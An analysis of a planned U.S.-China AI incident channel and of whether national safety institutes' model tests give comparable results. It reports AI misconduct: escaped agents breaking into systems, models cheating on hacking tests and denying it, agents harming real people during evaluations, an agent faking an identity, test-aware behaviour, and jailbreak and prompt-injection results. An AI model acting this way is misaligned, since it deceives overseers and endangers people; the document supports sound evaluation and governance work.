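The two governments have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and, in principle, to have a channel for incidents. They have not announced what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. Public statements also don't identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent wants the warnings to be prompt, but nobody has set a deadline. Neither government's text mentions open-weight models.

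Some indirect evidence suggests that the channel isn't operating. At the same September summit, the two countries endorsed a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts. The White House announced that the board had started work, and China's commerce ministry announced that the board had met by video on November 13, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Neither government has made a similar announcement about the incident channel. Officials may be exchanging messages quietly, but without an agreed threshold they would have to decide case by case what to send.

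### How an alert differs from an incident report

Companies usually send incident reports to a regulator days after the event, so that others can learn from it. A government alert is a warning to another government during the event, usually given in secret, and is mainly meant to prevent a dangerous misunderstanding and give the other side time to protect itself.

Suppose an American laboratory loses control of AI agents during a test, and they break into the computers of a port in Ningbo. Chinese security officials would see an intrusion from American addresses, but couldn't tell whether agents had escaped from a test or the National Security Agency was attacking. An alert sent within the hour could list the addresses, say that the laboratory is shutting the agents down and give a phone number. A later report could explain why the agents escaped. The example is plausible because a swarm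 of 700 OpenAI agents carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).

For warnings to work, someone in Beijing has to be available at any hour and have the authority to wake the right people. An official in Washington also has to know, without calling a meeting, that an incident should be reported. Agreeing on a threshold in advance helps because it makes an alert a routine duty and less of an admission of fault.

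The person in Beijing then has to be sure the message came from the American government and not from a hacker who wants to start a quarrel. Codes and dedicated lines can show who sent a message, but not whether it is true. A government that had attacked the port on purpose might send the same alert. The sender therefore has to include something the other side can check, such as addresses that stop sending traffic at the promised time.

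Drills show whether these arrangements work before anybody needs them. They reveal wrong phone numbers, bad translations and officials who don't know they are on the list. They also give both sides what *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls "a habit of talking".

### Two nuclear precedents

Some commentators have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. It was actually a teleprinter link, because written messages are easier to translate and harder to misread than speech. Operators sent a test message every hour to catch failures quickly.

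In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on what to use their hotline for. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised to give immediate notice if its missile warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference that could create such a risk. Finally, each agreed to give advance notice of missile tests that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

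The agreement relied on each side to judge its own incidents, and neither liked to admit that its warning systems had failed. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false, but Moscow didn't tell Washington, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. The Soviets did better in October 1986, when an explosion crippled one of their nuclear-armed submarines near Bermuda and Mikhail Gorbachev informed President Reagan within about a day. The accident was probably easier to report than the false alarm because American forces could see it for themselves.

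The second precedent is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which both the United States and China have joined. Governments adopted it five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet Union had acknowledged the accident only on April 28, after workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout. Under the convention, a country that has a nuclear accident that may affect others must notify them, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and give the accident's nature, time and exact location.

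| | 1971 U.S.-Soviet measures | 1986 convention | U.S.-China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the warning | The other superpower | Every country the accident may affect, and the IAEA | The other government |
| What triggers it | Incidents that could create a risk of nuclear war | A radioactive release that may cross a border and matter for safety there | Not announced |
| Who answers | Hotline staff in each capital | National contact points on call at all hours | Not announced |
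| Practice | Hourly test messages | Regular IAEA exercises | None announced |

The convention has failed too. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Later research traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied responsibility, and no country reported a release that could explain the cloud. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so a government could argue that the release fell below the convention's threshold.

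Other countries can detect radioactive fallout, so a government that stays silent about it risks being found out. An AI incident inside a company's network may leave no trace that a foreign government can see. An AI warning channel therefore probably has to depend more on the sender's willingness to report than the nuclear arrangements did.

The record of direct lines between Washington and Beijing isn't encouraging. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after U.S. planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

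Regular meetings have done somewhat better than emergency calls. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which naval and air officers from both countries have discussed dangerous encounters since 1998. They argue that such talks last when they are regular, narrow in scope and useful to both sides. But China called off the maritime talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

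### How far the channel should go

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accepts talks with China, but within limits. After the September summit he wrote, "International dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," and he also rejected "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A duty to send warnings would not conflict with this, since it would give nobody power over American companies. An international agency that received the warnings and kept the list of incidents that must be reported, as the IAEA does for nuclear accidents, would come closer to what he opposes.

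China would find such an agency easier to accept. Its foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo, said on September 28 that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The two governments can therefore agree more easily on a bilateral line than on anything that includes other countries.

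Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing and one of the more hopeful analysts, told Lim and Kok that the line could become the first U.S.-China mechanism specifically for AI crises. He said it requires only shared vulnerabilities, not strategic trust. The university's Center for International Security and Strategy (Tsinghua CISS) recommends starting with misuse by criminals and other non-state actors. That would be a good starting point for open models, because neither government wants ransomware gangs to have better tools.

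Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, agrees that the two countries could set up the line but doubts that they will use it effectively. He also notes that private companies have no part in it. This is a serious gap, because companies will usually be the first to know about an incident such as an escaped agent, and officials can't send an alert if the company hasn't told anyone.

Analysts disagree about what the dialogue should aim for. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that two existing proposals are too ambitious. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some constraints on AI development in both countries. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants a crisis mechanism with red lines on subjects such as cyber operations and biosecurity. Brookings is probably right about the next few months,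 since the presidents have not yet defined "minimum guardrails". But for a crisis line to work, the two countries need to adopt at least one part of Triolo's plan by agreeing which events should trigger a call.

### An alert about an open model

Bessent has spoken of each side warning the other about incidents involving its own models. That works for an escaped agent in a company's laboratory, but an open model's country of origin may be the last to learn of an incident. If American investigators discovered that a gang was hacking hospitals with a derivative of the Beijing developer's model, the United States would have to warn China about a Chinese model.

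Beijing could easily take this as an accusation, or as an attempt to scare away the model's users. In September three U.S. agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, and China called the accusation groundless. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described Chinese models used in cyberattacks as "dangerous".

However, the claim would be unusually easy to check. In the Ningbo example, China has to rely on the American account for much of what happened inside the laboratory. Here the Americans could send the hash of the derivative's weights and a description of what it did, and Chinese engineers could run the same file. They could confirm what the model can do, but not that the gang had used it.

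If Chinese officials were convinced, they could warn their own hospitals, which may run the same vulnerable software, and ask hosts in China to block the derivative. They could also ask the developer to release a corrected version and do more testing before publishing the next one. None of this would affect the gang's copy, and even an alert on the day of release might come too late to stop a determined person from getting the model.

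Speed would still matter for everyone else. If a dangerous new model spread as fast as gpt-oss-120b, at about 100,000 downloads a day, an alert that took three days to reach the main download sites would arrive after some 300,000 downloads. An earlier alert would leave fewer casual users with copies and give hospitals more time to fix their software. The best time to send one is before release, but the government may prefer to keep quiet because it would be telling its rival what an unreleased model can do.

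Both governments would also have to decide how much to put in an alert. The exact method the gang used would help defenders test their systems, but it would also give the other country's hackers a working attack. The hash and the name of the vulnerable software are safer to send and would probably be enough for a first message. If the software's makers haven't yet fixed the flaw, even the software's name gives hackers a clue about where to look.

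The channel also connects only the United States and China. The host in Frankfurt may be serving the derivative to the gang, and the next hospital attacked may be in Kampala. Under the 1986 convention, countries that an accident may affect have a right to be told about it. The U.S.-China texts create no such right, so Germany and Uganda would depend on Washington or Beijing to forward the alert.

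## Can different countries' safety tests give comparable results?

If the US government sent the Chinese government the hash of a dangerous model, Chinese engineers could test exactly the same file but might still get a different score. In the autumn of 2024, government institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore tested the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on the same public set of school math problems. The American team measured 96.4 percent correct answers, while the Singaporean team first measured 89.9 percent.

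The three teams met every week and had no reason to mislead each other, so they shared their code and read the logs together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap to the test software. The teams had set different limits on the length of the model's output, and their programs extracted its final answer in different ways. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent. Rivals unwilling to share their logs would probably have kept arguing about the model.

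### What two laboratories have to hold constant

Even if a hash confirms that two laboratories downloaded the same weights, one of them may then compress the weights to fit on cheaper machines, which can make the model a little worse. A laboratory that rents the model from a host may not know whether the host has compressed it. The Network's guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), warns that hosts can serve the same model with "materially different capabilities". It advises testers to try a few questions first and investigate if the results are far from published scores.

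Both laboratories also need to use the same prompts, including any worked examples, and the same temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Even at a temperature of zero, the answers can vary, partly because hosts process many requests together. If the model can use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, both laboratories have to supply the same ones and allow the same number of tokens.

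The number of attempts a test allows can greatly change the reported success rate. If a model breaks into a system on 30 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 97 percent of the time. Two laboratories could therefore correctly report 30 percent and 97 percent for the same model if one scored each attempt separately and the other counted any success in ten attempts.

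The laboratories also have to grade answers in the same way. A program can check the answer to a math problem, but testers often have a second language model, called a judge, grade open-ended answers using written rules. Grades differ between judges, and between judges and people, so two laboratories should use the same judge and check a sample of its grades by hand.

Elicitation effort is the hardest thing to match. NAAIMES recommends that testers improve their prompts on 70 to 80 percent of the questions and report results only on the rest, because prompts tuned on the final questions may work unusually well only on those questions. This makes scores less likely to be inflated, but it doesn't settle how long to keep tuning, so one team might stop after an afternoon and another after a month.

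### The Network's joint exercises

The Network has published three joint exercises, which were mainly meant to improve testing methods and not to rate the models.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, both open-weight | For fraud and leaks, one closed and one open-weight model; for hacking, two open-weight models; none named |
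| Tasks | School math, reading comprehension, general knowledge | Harmful requests; hacking | Fraud and leaks of private data; hacking |
| Languages | 14 for general knowledge | 10 for harmful requests | 9 for fraud and leaks |
| Who ran the models | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore and Britain, with reruns by Australia and Japan | Singapore, France and South Korea; Britain, the EU and Australia for hacking |
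| Other members | Gave advice and discussed the results | Translated, graded or helped with analysis | Translated, graded or helped with analysis; the United States did not take part |

Some questions in the November 2024 reading test had no answer in the text, and a good model would recognize this instead of inventing an answer. The three institutes tested the same weights but deliberately wrote different prompts. The American prompt told the model to reason step by step and gave it detailed instructions. With that prompt the model scored 82.7 out of 100, compared with 77.5 with Singapore's and 73.3 with Britain's. If each institute had been testing its own country's model, these scores would have made the American model seem the best by a wide margin.

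The American institute also ran the general knowledge questions, and the model did much worse in Swahili and Yoruba than in English. The worked examples were all in English, which may have contributed to the gap.

For the February 2025 exercise, members translated some 700 English prompts, most of them asking for help with something harmful, into nine other languages. Singapore ran all the prompts on two models, and native speakers at the institutes graded the answers. An acceptable answer had to be relevant and give no help with the harm. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that one model averaged 85.1 percent acceptable answers and the other 73.7 percent, but they do not identify which was which. Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15 points of English. Both models did worst on prompts designed to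 make them ignore their instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of these prompts. On privacy, results were worse in English than in several other languages.

The judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers, 15 percent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 percent of the Mandarin ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, the answer began with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. One question was whether a lock of a named man's hair would do for a DNA test. The model explained what the test needs and suggested asking a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it. So two countries could get different safety scores from the same answers if one relied on the judge and the other on human graders.

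Vij and colleagues describe Gemma 2 and Mistral Large as each having 20 to 30 billion parameters. That fits Gemma 2, which has 27 billion, but the versions of Mistral Large with public weights have 123 billion. Without a published hash to identify the file, someone who wanted to repeat the test would therefore have to ask the testers which one they used.

The hacking part of the exercise tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks, and on a private set from France. Members agreed on the prompts before they began, which saved time later, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

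### Testing agents

Agents were harder to grade. In the exercise the Network published in July 2025, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools for actions such as sending money. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a web page or file containing a malicious instruction. Others were harmless requests that an agent could easily carry out carelessly, such as posting a batch of messages when one contained a password.

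The larger, closed model passed between 33 and 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller, open-weight model between 14 and 35 percent. A failure didn't always mean unsafe behavior, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task and, in some cases, if it couldn't use its tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. The pass rate therefore reflects both unsafe behavior and lack of skill. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, recommend a separate rate for each kind of task.

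One of the two judges used this time disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Both were usually more lenient than the human graders, but stricter in Mandarin. Applying the same correction for leniency to every language would therefore make the Mandarin results less accurate.

For hacking, Britain, the EU and Australia ran two open-weight models on Cybench and on 79 easier tasks from a set called InterCode. The starting point was ten attempts at each task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and a temperature of 0.7. The testers then varied one setting at a time:

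- **Temperature:** One model did worse at higher temperatures. The other hardly changed, probably because other settings already limited how random its answers could be.
- **Prompts:** Changing the prompt had no clear effect, unlike in the 2024 reading test.
- **Tokens:** Extra tokens made little difference after the first million.
- **Attempts:** The uncertainty in the scores fell over the first five attempts and then leveled off. One model solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks on some attempts but not on others.
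- **Benchmark:** This mattered most. The stronger model solved 67.5 percent of its InterCode attempts but only 10.5 percent on Cybench.

The prompt results differed, probably because instructions matter more when a model has to decide whether a question has an answer than when it is trying to break into a computer. So the exercises don't show which settings laboratories can ignore in every test. Laboratories would have to run a small trial for each new kind of test.

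Some failures came from faults in the tests rather than from the models. The instructions for one task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone ruined four out of ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment in 40 percent of one model's failures and 13 percent of the other's. Keyword searches are crude, but a difference that large could distort a comparison between the models.

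The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also describes the EU's part in these tests. The United States contributed only indirectly, through its center's version of Cybench, which the testers used.

### Joint tests since then

The January 2026 versions of the language and agent reports describe the 2025 exercises, not new ones. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) still counted only three published exercises.

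In a smaller joint test in July 2026, the British and American institutes examined the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose maker was about to publish the weights. They found that it trailed the leading American models, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). However, institutes can test a model jointly without running the same tests. When the two institutes tested OpenAI's closed model o1 in December 2024, they ran "separate but complementary tests", according to NIST. That is a sensible way to cover more ground, but it can't show whether the institutes would have got the same result on the same test.

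Most members have also had little practice running the tests. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute went from grading answers to writing new tasks about fraud, but there is no record of it running a model in any exercise. Open weights would let it check the others' results, but it would still need computers that can run the model and people who know how to set up the test.

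### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the Network published the principles its members had agreed on for automated evaluations. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, there are eight:

- State the purpose before designing the evaluation.
- Explain the methods well enough for others to repeat it.
- Choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test to suit.
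- Check the results for mistakes, for instance by reading transcripts, even on a small budget.
- Describe each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings understandable to people outside the field.
- Estimate the uncertainty, and make the test resemble real use.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

The eight principles are hard to object to, partly because they leave the difficult choices to each institute. Two institutes could follow all eight and still get scores nine points apart on a reading test, since the principles require them to report their prompts but not to use the same ones. Reporting is still valuable, because a reader who can see both prompts has a good chance of working out what caused the gap.

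The members didn't agree on whether every evaluation needs a risk model, meaning an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. They also left open what to test first when money is short, what to publish, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of just the model inside it. A fairly rigid template would be best for comparing results, at least for the basic settings, because readers would notice if a box for the temperature were left empty.

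Several members have since suggested answers. France's institute proposes that testers first ask what decision the result will inform, then start with tests that need few resources and go deeper only if they find something. Singapore's institute has written about testing whole systems. The Network's July guidance leaves the difficulties specific to testing agents to other documents, so it doesn't settle the hardest problems from the 2025 exercise. UK AISI says members plan to concentrate on agents next.

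### A gap of seven points

Suppose institutes in Seoul and London each ask the Beijing developer's chatbot model 200 questions about medicines. Seoul records 30 unsafe answers, or 15 percent, and London records 44, or 22 percent. The institutes should check whether chance could explain the difference before they look for a cause.

If each institute drew its questions separately and at random from a large pool, the standard error of the difference is:

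√(0.15 × 0.85 / 200 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 200) ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points

The gap of 7 points is about 1.8 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96, which chance alone would exceed about one time in twenty. The institutes therefore can't rule out chance, but they also can't conclude that their results agree, because the data are compatible with a true gap of anywhere from about −1 to 15 points. With 235 questions each, the same percentages would have just reached the threshold.

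Now suppose that both institutes used the same 200 questions, and that 26 of these got unsafe answers in both places, 4 only in Seoul and 18 only in London. The totals are still 30 and 44, but the institutes disagree on only 22 questions, and London got the unsafe answer on 18 of them. The gap is now about three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. If instead 4 questions had got unsafe answers in both places, 26 only in Seoul and 40 only in London, the gap would be about 1.7 standard errors. The two percentages are the same in both cases, so a reader who had only those percentages could not tell which case applied.

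Repeating questions causes a similar problem. If an institute collects 200 answers by asking 20 questions ten times each, and the model always gives the same answer to the same question, the institute learns no more than it would from 20 answers. If both institutes did this with different sets of 20 questions, a gap of 7 points would be only about 0.6 standard errors.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3) that evaluators should state the statistical model behind a score. They distinguish two meanings of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well an AI model does on the particular questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the much larger set of possible similar questions.

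The pharmacy chain in Kampala mostly cares about its chatbot's generalized accuracy, because customers will ask questions that aren't among the 200 in the test. Generalized accuracy is also more uncertain, since another 200 questions might have been easier or harder. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A government that announces one country's model is safer than another's should state which kind of accuracy it measured.

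Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, a method that is common in other fields. In a simple version, p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, and:

log(p / (1 − p)) = the model's ability − the question's difficulty

The method estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together from all the results. It can often measure uncertainty more precisely than a simple average, but it depends on more assumptions, such as those about how difficulty varies across questions. Keller and colleagues tried it on 22 models and three benchmarks.

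The method can also show where more testing would help. According to NIST's summary, the models averaged roughly 83 percent both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. They were less consistent across repeated attempts at the same question on the logic test, while their results varied more between questions on the table test. A laboratory with money for more testing should therefore probably repeat the logic questions more often and add new questions about tables.

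None of this shows whether two laboratories used different prompts. Suppose the chatbot answers 30 of the 200 questions unsafely whatever the prompt, and another 14 unsafely unless the prompt tells it to send customers to a pharmacist when in doubt. Because Seoul's prompt includes that instruction and London's doesn't, Seoul finds 15 percent of answers unsafe and London finds 22 percent.

Asking more questions would only make this gap look more convincing, without explaining it. British and American scores on the 2024 reading test were about 19 standard errors apart, if the published margins are standard errors, even though the weights were identical. It would be better for Seoul and London to swap prompts and rerun the test. If London's figure falls to 15 percent with Seoul's prompt, they have found the cause. If it stays at 22 percent, they can swap judges next, and then compare the weights.

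### Models that have seen the test, or notice it

A model may have trained on the test questions, which testers call contamination. Its score then partly reflects memory. Contamination can be deliberate, or it can happen by accident because developers collect huge amounts of text from the web, including public benchmarks. Testers can look for it by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the model gets 90 percent on the public questions and 75 percent on the new ones, it has probably seen some of the public ones.

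Contamination can affect comparisons between languages too. When the Network translated its English prompts into Telugu, the Telugu versions were new, while the originals had been public for some time. A model's results in English and another language might therefore differ partly because the model had seen one version before. The exercises weren't designed to measure this effect.

Some models cheat during tests, for example by searching the web for the answers, switching off a check that they are failing, or finding a solution that the testers left on the machine. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that UK AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks and that all five cheated. Most did not acknowledge it when asked, so testers can't rely on the model's own account and have to read the logs. Laboratories also need a common rule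 for scoring these cases. If one counts a stolen answer as a success, another counts it as a failure, and a third leaves the task out, they can get three different scores from the same logs.

The easiest way to prevent some of this cheating is to turn off internet access, but that also changes the test. UK AISI had given agents internet access in its hacking evaluations because real attackers have it. In a few runs, the agents acted against real people outside the test. The institute reported this in August 2026 and paused its riskiest evaluations. By October it was ready to resume most of its work, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anyone comparing hacking scores from before and after the change should check what the agents could reach, because a lower score might only reflect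 a more restricted network.

Models may also behave differently if they recognize a test. In the 2025 exercise, an agent created a fake identity and applied for an American Social Security number with it, then described the task as a simulation and urged responsible use. In English, testers noticed at least two such cases with the closed model and five with the open-weight one. This could bias a score in either direction, because a model might do something in an obvious simulation that it would refuse to do with a real bank, or behave well only because it has detected a test. A laboratory with a more convincing fake bank could get a different result. NAAIMES asks testers to report any remarks about a task being simulated, but warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

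### What counts as unsafe

Countries can disagree about which answers are unsafe, even when the answers are identical and the graders are careful. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers in the 2025 language exercise. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone violate the copyright of a work by T. S. Eliot, who died in 1965. In Canada that copyright expired at the start of 2016, so there was nothing to violate. In Britain, copyright lasts 70 years after the author's death, so Eliot's runs until the end of 2035 and the same helpful answer could be unacceptable there.

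Other cases depend on judgment. Graders of the agent tasks disagreed about whether it is safe to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. When an agent started on a criminal task and then stopped to ask for details, people usually failed it for partly complying, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished.

Translation adds further problems. Literal translations left English names in the middle of foreign sentences, and a few prompts mentioned Japanese celebrities that a model might not identify in another language. In the agent tests, translators sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, so the tool stopped working. French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi speakers often avoid blunt refusals, which makes it harder to count refusals consistently. In Telugu, models sometimes wrote nonsense, and if graders count nonsense as safe, a model with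 very poor Telugu output will look very safe in that language. The testers eventually added a "not applicable" label for such responses, but graders differed in how readily they used it.

No Chinese institution took part in these exercises, although they included Mandarin. Disagreement with China would go deeper than copyright terms. China's national standard for generative AI services lists violations of "core socialist values" first among its risks. A model that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests would do well by that standard, but testers in London would call it censored. A common benchmark would therefore have to start with harms that both governments want to prevent, such as a hospital break-in, a nerve agent or a wrong dose of blood thinner.

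### Public and secret tests

Anyone can read the questions in a public test, find mistakes in them and repeat the results. But developers can train on it, and some questions are too dangerous to publish. A secret test avoids both problems, but outsiders have to trust whoever wrote it. It might contain bad questions, or questions chosen to make one country's models look worse.

Open weights make it somewhat easier to keep test questions secret. To test a closed model, a laboratory normally has to send its questions to the developer's machines, where they may end up in the logs. With an open-weight model, it can run the test on its own machines, disconnected from the internet. There is also some precedent for friendly countries sharing secret questions, since Britain ran France's private hacking benchmark in the 2025 exercise. The United States is very unlikely to share a similar benchmark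 with China.

Rival governments could still share a good deal of the rest.

| Part of the test | Could rivals share it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Method: tools, attempts, token limits, statistical model | Yes | They would have to leave out techniques for defeating safeguards |
| Format: grading categories, report template, file layout | Yes | The categories have to work in every language |
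| Harmless practice questions | Yes | Developers will train on them |
| Thresholds | Yes, once they know how the tests compare | Countries want different limits |
| Scores | Usually | A high score tells criminals which model to download |
| Dangerous questions, model answers and working attacks | No | They are useful to an attacker |

The practice questions would let each laboratory check its set-up. If laboratories in Washington and Beijing both ran 500 harmless questions on the same weights and got very different scores, they would know to fix their software before testing anything dangerous.

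Two governments could compare their secret tests without revealing the questions. Each would write its own test to a shared description, such as a list of the stages of a cyberattack to cover. Both would then run their tests on the same three old open-weight models. If the models scored 20, 40 and 60 percent on the American test and 25, 45 and 65 percent on the Chinese one, the Chinese test would be about five points easier, and officials could adjust for that. If the tests ranked the models differently, they would probably be measuring different abilities. Three models would be enough to reveal a serious mismatch, though too few to calculate a precise adjustment.

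Either side could lie about its scores. Each could publish a hash of its question file before testing, which would make it hard to change the questions later without getting caught. The hash wouldn't prove that the reported scores were honest, though. If both sides were willing to show their questions to a country they trusted, perhaps Singapore, that country could run both tests on sealed machines.

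The threshold also needs a rule about uncertainty. Suppose the two governments agree that no model should give unsafe answers to more than 15 percent of a set of questions. A model that gives 30 unsafe answers out of 200 is exactly at the limit, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 20 percent. If the developer has to show that the whole range is below 15 percent, a model can pass with at most about 20 unsafe answers, compared with about 40 if the government has to show that the whole range is above it.

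## What have U.S. tests of Chinese open models found, and how fair are they?

The United States and China have not agreed on any test or threshold. Meanwhile, the U.S. center has tested Chinese open models by its own methods. It published at least six assessments between September 2025 and September 2026, all under the name CAISI, and carried out one of them with Britain. The table covers the first five.

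| Published | Chinese models | Main comparison models | Ability | Security and safeguards | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind the best U.S. model on almost every benchmark | Much easier to hijack and jailbreak | Four times as many misleading party narratives |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Best Chinese model so far, behind the U.S. leaders | No results | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
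| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind | No results | No results |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Mixed | No results |
| July 2026, with UK AISI | Kimi K3 | Leading U.S. models, GLM-5.2 | Behind the U.S. leaders at hacking, ahead of GLM-5.2 | Did not prevent attempts at hacking | No results |

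### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.3

The DeepSeek assessment was the harshest. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompting trick that gets around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

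To assess political content, CAISI measures how often a model's answers agree with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English, so a test only in English would have missed most of this agreement. CAISI found very little censorship in Spanish or Arabic. Because CAISI had added questions since September, these scores aren't comparable with those in the DeepSeek report.

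CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro mostly measured ability. CAISI combined the benchmark results using the ability-minus-difficulty formula, on a scale where 400 points means a tenfold change in the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

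By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI estimated eight months. The two estimates come from different tests. V4 Pro did nearly as well as GPT-5.5 on public science and math questions, scoring 90 percent against 96 on one set and 97 against 100 on another. It did far worse on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test (44 percent against 78), and on a partly secret set of abstract puzzles (46 against 79). DeepSeek may have reported the tests that suited it, or the model may have learned from public questions. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance. But that same month, Epoch AI estimated that open models were an average of four months behind closed ones in general ability. That is not a direct comparison of Chinese and American models, but the leading open models are Chinese, so the choice of benchmarks probably accounts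 for much of the difference between the estimates.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was more favorable. Z.ai had placed the model between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the results don't support that, since GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. GLM-5.2 did refuse most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. Its refusals seem to have depended on the wording, because it didn't refuse any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a browser component. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The biology test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right, so a model that confidently made things up would look dangerous.

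The joint test of Kimi K3 took place before Moonshot published the weights, and the two institutes ran only a few hacking tests. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts. NIST points out that the network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

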